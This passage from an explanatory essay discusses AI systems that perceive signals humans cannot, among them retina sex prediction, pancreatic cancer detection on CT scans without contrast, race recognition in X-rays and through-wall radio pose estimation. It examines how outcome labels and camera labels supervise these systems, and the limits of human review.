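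These maps showed which parts of each photograph the network relied on, but not which features in those parts mattered. Dieck and colleagues then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with confidence, and noticed that the angle between certain blood vessels tended to be narrower in women. They found no comparable difference in the macula, even after marking the fovea and optic disc by hand in 15,000 photographs.

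They could also reject one explanation without seeing any sign themselves. In each cell of a woman's body, one of the two X chromosomes is normally inactive, which might leave a pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female, so it was probably not relying on that pattern.

Dieck and colleagues made an online quiz to test whether people could use the vessel angles. Participants took a tutorial, practiced on 50 photographs with immediate feedback, and were then tested on 50 more. The 210 people who completed it, including about 30 ophthalmologists, averaged 54%. The improvement over chance was statistically significant but small, and the ophthalmologists did no better than the rest. Pooling everyone's answers gave 58%. The best participants scored around 70%, but they may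 not have learned to see the difference, because with 50 questions each, a few of 210 people would score that high by luck even if everyone's true accuracy were 54%.

Yamashita and colleagues started from features that doctors already knew how to measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a later paper from the group, reports that women's retinas had a more oval optic disc, more green and blue in their color, and one artery that ran closer to the fovea. A statistical formula combining the measurements reached an area under the curve of 0.78 in young adults. This shows that a computer can do much better than guessing with measurements that people understand, but not that people can make the judgment by eye.

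Training has worked better with specialists. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network, examined maps of what it responded to, and used what they noticed to form hypotheses about differences between men's and women's retinas. They then taught the resulting features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards their performance rose by 2.63 standard deviations. They clearly learned something, since this is a very large effect, but we can't tell from it how accurate they became. If their scores typically varied by 5 percentage points, for example, the gain would be about 13 points.

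This network also limited what the ophthalmologists could learn. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) shows in a table that the 2023 network learned from 3,306 photographs and reached an area under the curve of only 0.73. Korot and colleagues had used 173,819 photographs to reach 0.93. The two figures come from different test photographs, but Korot and colleagues' network very probably used signs that the 2023 network never found and so could not teach.

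Much of what the best networks detect remains unexplained. Their predictions of sex are worse when the fovea is diseased, which suggests that the fovea carries information about sex, but Dieck and colleagues could not identify that information. They concluded that some of the features may be "unconceivable to us". Korot and colleagues suspect that the networks combine tiny variations across more pixels than any person could.

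Partly trained people would do little to help check such a network. Suppose someone with the quiz's average accuracy of 54% reviews the answers of Dieck and colleagues' network, and that the two make their mistakes independently. The network is wrong 17.1% of the time overall and would be wrong in 19.5% of the cases where the reviewer disagreed with it. With a reviewer who really was 70% accurate, that figure would rise to 32.5%. Disagreement would then be a useful reason to look for other evidence, but a reviewer who overruled the network each time would replace right answers with wrong ones about twice as often as they corrected wrong ones.

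## Systems that perceive what people cannot, and where their labels come from

The retina networks could learn to recognize a patient's sex because their labels came from patient records, not from anyone's reading of the photographs. Other systems that perceive more than people do have also mostly learned from outcome labels, and their developers often couldn't have labeled the images correctly by looking at them.

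The main problem with training on radiologists' judgments is that the student learns to call a scan normal whenever radiologists would miss the cancer. Outcome labels avoid this by recording who later developed cancer, so a student that detects a faint sign is rewarded for reporting it even if no one else can see it.

### Pancreatic cancer on scans without contrast

Radiologists usually look for pancreatic cancer on CT scans of patients who have received a contrast agent, which makes tumors stand out. Hospitals also perform many CT scans without contrast, but doctors long considered it impossible to identify the cancer on those. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes PANDA, a system trained to do it.

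PANDA's training set covered 3,208 patients at one institution in Shanghai. For patients with a tumor or other lesion, the label came from pathologists who had examined tissue from surgery. For healthy patients, it came from two years of follow-up. PANDA also learned from outlines of the pancreas and the lesion, which annotators drew on contrast scans of the same patients and software transferred to the scans without contrast. So part of the supervision came from people looking at images, but their images were better than the ones PANDA was given.

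The researchers compared PANDA with radiologists on 291 other patients from the same institution, 108 of whom had the cancer. The table's rates for people follow from the differences the study reports.

| Who read the scans | Contrast agent | Cancers identified | Other patients correctly cleared of this cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 radiologists, on average | No | 58.5% | 91.0% |
| The same 33, shown PANDA's findings | No | 79.0% | 94.1% |
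| 15 pancreas specialists, on average | Yes | 79.6% | 96.8% |
| PANDA alone | No | 92.6% | 97.3% |

PANDA found 34.1 percentage points more of the cancers than the average radiologist did on the same scans. That average includes some trainees who found only 17% to 35% of them.

The second row bears directly on supervision. At least a month after their first attempt, the 33 radiologists judged the scans again with PANDA's outline of any lesion and its probability for each diagnosis. They improved a great deal but still missed 21% of the cancers, while PANDA alone missed about 7%, so they must have disregarded many correct findings. They also raised more false alarms than PANDA did. Giving them the final decision would therefore have led to more missed cancers and more false alarms than using PANDA alone. Doctors in a clinic might do better, because they know more about a patient than age and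 sex, which was all these readers had besides the scans.

The specialists with contrast scans could see nearly all the lesions. PANDA led them by only 2.9 points at detecting lesions of any kind, and most of its advantage came from telling this cancer apart from other conditions. A doctor who can't find PANDA's tumor on the original scan can therefore check the claim by ordering a contrast scan, which will usually show the tumor.

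PANDA also worked well outside Shanghai. Among 5,337 patients at nine other centers in China, Taiwan and the Czech Republic, it detected 93.3% of lesions and correctly cleared 98.8% of healthy patients. When Cao and colleagues ran it on 20,530 consecutive patients from ordinary hospital care, the figures were 92.9% and 99.9%.

The largest comparison with radiologists on contrast scans is PANORAMA, an open benchmark. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (Khan, Belhaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's AI system reached an area under the curve of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for 68 radiologists from 12 countries, and raised fewer false alarms. The margin looks much smaller than PANDA's, probably in part because these radiologists had the kind of scan they normally use. The result shows that AI can outperform radiologists on contrast scans, but it isn't evidence about outcome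 labels because the review doesn't give the source of PANORAMA's labels.

### Scans that looked normal

The more striking systems flag scans on which experts saw no tumor. To train one, researchers search hospital archives for scans of patients who later developed pancreatic cancer and add scans of similar patients who didn't. They label each scan by whether the patient was later diagnosed. Khan and colleagues describe three such systems, including the Mayo Clinic's REDMOD.

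| System | Area under the curve | Cancers detected | Median time before diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical features of the pancreas (2022) | 0.98 | 95% | About 400 days |
| Three-dimensional neural network | 0.91 | 75% | 475 days |
| REDMOD, its successor | 0.82 | 73% | – |

Two radiologists reached only 0.66 on the scans in the first row. *Personalized Medical Approach in Gastrointestinal Surgical Oncology* (Kim, 2025) reports that those scans were taken 3 to 36 months before diagnosis. The 95% comes from *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* (Shen, Jamali and Katona, 2025), which also reports that the system classified 90% of the other patients' scans correctly.

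The figures fall from row to row, but the systems were tested on different scans, so this doesn't show that the later ones are worse. REDMOD's test was more demanding in at least one respect, because its developers tried to imitate a population in which cancer is less common. They included about one cancer case for every six without cancer, which is still far more cancer than any screening program would encounter.

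All three systems performed well on old scans from collections with a higher share of cancer cases than normal. As of October 2026, Khan and colleagues had found no study that tested any of them prospectively, on new patients among whom cancer occurred at its true frequency. They also found none showing that using AI on pancreatic scans led to earlier diagnosis, more successful surgery or longer survival. PANDA's test on 20,530 patients was retrospective too. The review's search was not exhaustive, so it could have missed a recent trial.

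The prospective studies they did find concern other methods. In a randomized trial at a single hospital, an AI device helped doctors recognize lesions during endoscopic ultrasound, which examines the pancreas with a probe inside the digestive tract. A larger trial, still under way, selects people for testing by a simple score based on weight change, blood sugar and age. Neither trial tests whether AI can find cancer on a scan that looks normal. The evidence that it can is good, but all of it comes from patients whose outcomes were already on record.

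### Race in X-rays

In cancer detection, researchers look for a signal that radiologists miss, but a model can also pick up a signal that nobody wanted it to have. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary neural networks to predict patients' race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which radiologists widely believe is almost impossible. The labels were the patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category rather than a genetic one.

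The networks were very accurate, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The researchers then tried to predict race from other information to see whether the networks had simply found a known difference between groups of patients. A model that guesses at random has an area under the curve of 0.5.

| Information available to the model | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
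| X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |

None of these explanations accounts for much of the networks' performance. The networks also did about as well within groups of patients with similar body-mass index, and after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images to remove information about bone density.

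The researchers then trained networks on filtered X-rays. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. The networks performed well until the low-pass filter had blurred the X-rays severely. With the high-pass filter, they performed well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. When the images were shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, the networks did slightly better than chance. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, so the signal isn't confined to one place either.

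The researchers could not identify any feature of the images that explained the result. With the retinas, people at least found that the angle between certain vessels carried some of the information.

Two results fit less well. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an area of only 0.66 on chest X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the result was low because the study reused a network trained on other hospitals' images and adjusted only the final layers. In their own tests, a network trained on data in which disease was equally common in each group reached 0.75, well below the usual figure. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from, but the article doesn't discuss the drop. The main finding still looks secure, since it held across several large collections and many kinds of image.

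### How an invisible signal could do harm

The ability to recognize race would matter little if models never used it for anything else. The danger is that a model trained to detect disease could use it to reproduce errors in its labels. Suppose that half of the patients whose X-rays show certain signs have a disease, but doctors have missed it more often in some groups than in others and recorded those patients as healthy. If *p* is the true rate of disease and *m<sub>g</sub>* is the share of cases that doctors missed in group *g*, the rate in the records is

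$$r_g = p\,(1-m_g)$$

If *p* is 50% and doctors miss 10% of cases in one group and 30% in the other, the recorded rates are 45% and 35%. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn to give patients with identical signs a probability of 45% in the first group and 35% in the second. If the hospital follows up every patient the model puts above 40%, it will follow up all of these patients in the first group and none in the second.

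A radiologist who compared two such X-rays would see the same signs in both and couldn't tell why the model scored them differently. Testing the model against more of the same records wouldn't expose the problem, because its probabilities would match them. A supervisor would need to know each patient's race and have better labels than the ones used in training.

Gichoya and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI models wrongly classified Black patients and female patients as healthy more often than White patients and male patients. They conclude that models appear to use their ability to recognize race in ways that produce different outcomes for different groups. They doubt that developers could prevent this by removing racial information from images, because nobody can isolate that information. They recommend checking every model's performance separately by race, sex and age.

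Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, accept that networks can recognize race but dispute part of that conclusion. A disease model turns an image into numbers, called features, and its final layer combines them into a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues tested whether a disease model had learned about race by freezing everything except the final layer and training a new final layer to predict race. The new layer succeeded, so the features contain racial information, but the original final layer might not have used it.

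An example with two features, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, shows how this is possible. Suppose the disease score is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the group score, which indicates the patient's group, is *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. Patients with features (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a disease score of 4, but their group scores are 2 and −2. A new final layer could therefore separate them by group, even though they get the same diagnosis.

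Glocker and colleagues also re-examined the differences in error rates. In one of the two X-ray collections they used, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average than other patients, and fluid around the lungs was less common among them. These imbalances can produce unequal error rates even if the model ignores race. When the researchers resampled the test images to balance age, race and frequency of disease, the disparities shrank but did not disappear.

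The dispute is hard to settle by experiment. A supervisor can test whether a model uses a scan by replacing the scan, as in the tests of AI judges. The equivalent test here would change only the racial signal in an X-ray and check whether the diagnosis changed, but nobody knows how to make that change. A disease model can clearly contain information its supervisors don't perceive, but much less is known about how often that information affects its answers.

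### Seeing people through walls

Radio sensing allows a cleaner test of whether a student can go beyond the cases its supervisor can label. Radio waves at WiFi frequencies pass through walls and reflect off people, so software could in principle use the reflections to work out how a person behind a wall is standing. But the readings look like blurry patches of color, and people can't mark the position of an elbow on them, so there is no obvious way to label training data.

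Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*, a conference paper from 2018, solved this by attaching a camera to the radio. An existing vision model, OpenPose, located people's joints in the camera images, and a second network learned to predict the same positions from the radio signal alone. They called the radio system RF-Pose. Its training minimized the total difference between the two sets of predictions:

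$$\min_{S}\sum_{(I,R)} L\big(T(I),\,S(R)\big)$$

Here *I* is a camera image and *R* is the radio signal recorded at the same time. *T* is the vision model that produces the labels, *S* is the radio network trained to match them, and *L* measures how far apart their predictions are. The predictions are maps of how likely each of 14 body parts, such as the left knee, is to be at each point in the image.

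The student network needed more than one reading at a time because the body acts like a mirror at these wavelengths, so an arm at the wrong angle reflects the signal away from the receiver and isn't detected. Zhao and colleagues gave the network 100 consecutive readings, covering a little over three seconds, so that it could combine readings that captured different limbs. With only six readings, its accuracy fell by half.

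They collected more than 50 hours of recordings in 50 places around their campus, such as cafeterias and corridors, and trained the network only on scenes that the camera could see. They tested it on people behind walls. To find out where those people were, they set up eight more cameras that could see them, and annotators marked the poses in those images. None of this footage went into training.

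The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 for finding each person and placing the joints accurately. In the second column, a loose match is enough for a pose to count as correct, while the third column requires a close match.

| System and scene | Overall | Loose match | Close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPose, visible people | 68.8 | 77.8 | 72.6 |
| RF-Pose, visible people | 62.4 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
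| RF-Pose, people behind walls | 58.1 | 85.0 | 66.1 |

OpenPose found nobody behind the walls. RF-Pose lost only 4.3 points there, although it had never trained on such a scene. The wall itself may have lowered its score by more than that, because the scenes behind walls contained at most three people, while the visible scenes used for training and testing contained up to 14. RF-Pose has trouble separating people who stand close together, so the smaller groups probably helped it.

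On the loose measure, the student also did better than its labeler, OpenPose, on visible people. OpenPose sometimes detected a person in a poster or a window reflection. These false detections had no matching radio reflection, so the student could not learn the mistake. Two AI models that read the same photograph are much more likely to share an error. The student was less precise about wrists and ankles because the radio signal has low resolution.

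### Why the student didn't copy the camera's blindness

RF-Pose could have learned to output either where people are, like a direct translator, or what the camera would show, like a human simulator. The two outputs are nearly the same in the training scenes. But if people were behind a wall, a network that had learned to simulate the camera would have indicated an empty room.

RF-Pose reported people behind walls, even though the camera that supplied its training labels couldn't see through them. Zhao and colleagues have a good explanation. A wall weakens the radio signal but leaves its structure intact, so the signal from a person behind a wall is much like the signal from a person in front of it. The researchers had also designed the network to respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it occurs. To leave out the people the camera couldn't see, the network would have had to learn an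 additional rule about walls, and nothing in its training rewarded that. This is encouraging because it shows that a supervisor's labels can train a student to report what the supervisor can't see.

But the result depended on leaving out cases where the camera supervising the network could not see the person. The researchers knew that a camera can't see through walls, so they never trained the network on a person behind a wall with the label "nobody". They also removed images with bad lighting. If they had included many scenes of hidden people with the camera's labels, training would have pushed the network to ignore people behind walls.

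A developer who trains on radiologists' readings can't make the same selection. The scans radiologists call normal include some with cancers they missed, and they don't know which ones. The developer could keep only the cancers radiologists see and use follow-up records to confirm that the other patients are healthy. The student might then recognize fainter cancers, as RF-Pose recognized people behind walls, if an early cancer looks like a faint version of a visible one. If early cancer changes the scan in some other way, training on visible tumors wouldn't teach the student to recognize it.

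Meng and Meng (2019) depended less on this kind of extension in *Through-Wall Pose Imaging in Real-Time with a Many-to-Many Encoder/Decoder Paradigm*. They placed obstacles of materials such as wood, brick and concrete in front of the radio but not the camera, so camera images could provide labels for people whom the radio detected through an obstacle. PANDA's developers similarly transferred outlines from contrast scans to scans without contrast. In both cases, the labeler had a clear view of what the student had to detect from poorer data.

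### What radar research still needs from cameras

Camera labels remain a bottleneck for this kind of sensing. In *MIMORPHEUS*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers have to synchronize the radar with the camera, align their coordinates and match each pose to the right echoes, then repeat much of this work for a new radar setup or environment. Large public collections of human poses come from cameras and include no radar echoes.

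Zhang and colleagues therefore used 180,420 pairs of real radar echoes and camera-labeled poses to train a generator that produces artificial echoes for a given pose. When they added its output to the training data of four existing radar systems, the average error in joint position fell by 7% to 11%, in one case from 41.2 to 36.6 millimeters. They also generated echoes for poses from public collections. One system trained only on echoes generated for a collection of mostly dance poses had an error of 35.8 millimeters on real echoes.

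But the method can go badly wrong. When the researchers skipped a step that first trains the generator on how poses and echoes correspond, adding its echoes increased the errors of three of the four systems to roughly double or more. The researchers noticed because they could test on real, labeled echoes. A developer without such labels could train on the bad data and not notice.

Like the training labels, those test labels came from a vision model run on camera images. The 36-millimeter error is therefore the distance from the camera model's estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the camera model tends to place hips a little too high, a radar system that does the same will score better than one that places them correctly. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by having people annotate their test images. Zhang and colleagues mention sensing through walls as a purpose of the technology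 but report no separate test on people behind walls.

Generated echoes may reduce how many recordings researchers need, but they still depend on cameras, because the generator learned how bodies relate to echoes from scenes that a camera could label. If some material distorted the signal in a way that was absent from those scenes, the generator would have no basis for imitating the distortion.

### Where outcome labels fall short

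Outcome labels often arrive late. PANDA's developers needed two years of follow-up before they could call a patient healthy, and even that may be too short. REDMOD detected 68% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed more than two years after the scan. Under a two-year rule, those scans could have been labelled healthy, and the correct detections would have counted as false alarms. Developers can avoid the wait by using archived scans, but only for the kinds of scan that hospitals were already making and the diseases they were already recording.

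Pancreatic cancer is a favorable case because it is so deadly that a missed tumor will usually be found later. A condition that causes few symptoms may never reach the records. Doctors also order a biopsy only when they suspect disease, so a label can depend on human judgment even when it comes from a laboratory. And if doctors act on an alarm early enough to prevent a disease, the records may show that the patient never had it.

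Labels are also scarce for rare conditions. PANDA can sort lesions into eight types, and at the external centers it assigned the right type 81.4% of the time. But its average accuracy across the types, with each type counted equally, was 52.6%, so it did much worse on some of the less common ones. *Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, a review of AI for reading CT and MRI scans, notes that most tumors are already large when doctors diagnose them, so training sets also contain few of the small ones that matter most for early treatment.

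A diagnosis is also a check on only one part of a scan report. Suppose a vision-language model reports that the tissue near the tail of the pancreas has an unusual texture, that the texture has changed since last year, and that the patient probably has early cancer. If doctors find cancer a year later, this supports the last claim but leaves the other two unverified. The model could have invented the texture and still been right about the cancer, and training on the diagnosis alone would reward the whole report, including the invented texture.

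A developer can ask RLAIF-V's labeler about any claim, but an outcome label exists only if someone recorded the outcome or can measure it, and most statements a model could make about an image have no such outcome. Patients can supply some labels that doctors can't. Glocker and colleagues mention that researchers studied unexplained racial differences in pain using a network that learned to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays.

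Even when the labels are correct, they establish how often a system is right across many patients. A doctor has to decide about one. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the system's sensitivity *s* (the share of cancers it detects), its specificity *c* (the share of healthy patients it clears) and the prevalence *π* (the share of patients who have cancer):

$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

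The three-dimensional network in the table of normal-looking scans had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. If it were used on 10,000 people, 1% of whom had an undetected cancer, it would correctly flag 75 people and wrongly flag 990. Only 7% of its alarms would be correct. All 1,065 flagged scans would look normal, so the doctor couldn't tell by looking which 75 came from people with cancer. The records would justify further tests for the group, but they wouldn't show whether any one person had cancer. With PANDA's specificity of 99.9%, the same population would produce only about 10 false alarms, which a contrast scan could usually identify.

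An average from one place may not hold in another. Khan and colleagues describe a model that predicted pancreatic cancer from the sequence of diagnoses in people's health records. It used no images, but its labels were also later diagnoses. Its area under the curve was 0.88 in Denmark but fell to 0.71 when researchers applied it in another country's health system, and they had to retrain it. The Danish figure also fell, to 0.83, when they left out events from the last three months before diagnosis. Some of those late entries may have reflected doctors' growing suspicion, which would make the prediction less impressive.

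Imaging systems can use similar shortcuts. If a hospital scans its cancer patients on one machine and most other patients on another, a network can score well by recognizing the machine. Its answers would match the outcome labels, so it would get full credit. Khan and colleagues note that the statistical features used in some pancreatic systems change with slice thickness and with the software that reconstructs the scan. Such a signal could be hard to find, as the results on race show. Trained radiologists couldn't locate that signal, even though it survived heavy filtering and was present in most parts of the image.

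Developers can look for shortcuts by testing at other hospitals, and PANDA's results at nine centers make it unlikely that it relies on a quirk of the Shanghai scanners. But such a test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at some of the hospitals. If doctors everywhere chose different scan settings for patients they were already worried about, a network that recognized those settings would pass at every hospital. It would fail on patients whom no doctor yet suspects of having cancer, for whom early detection is most useful.
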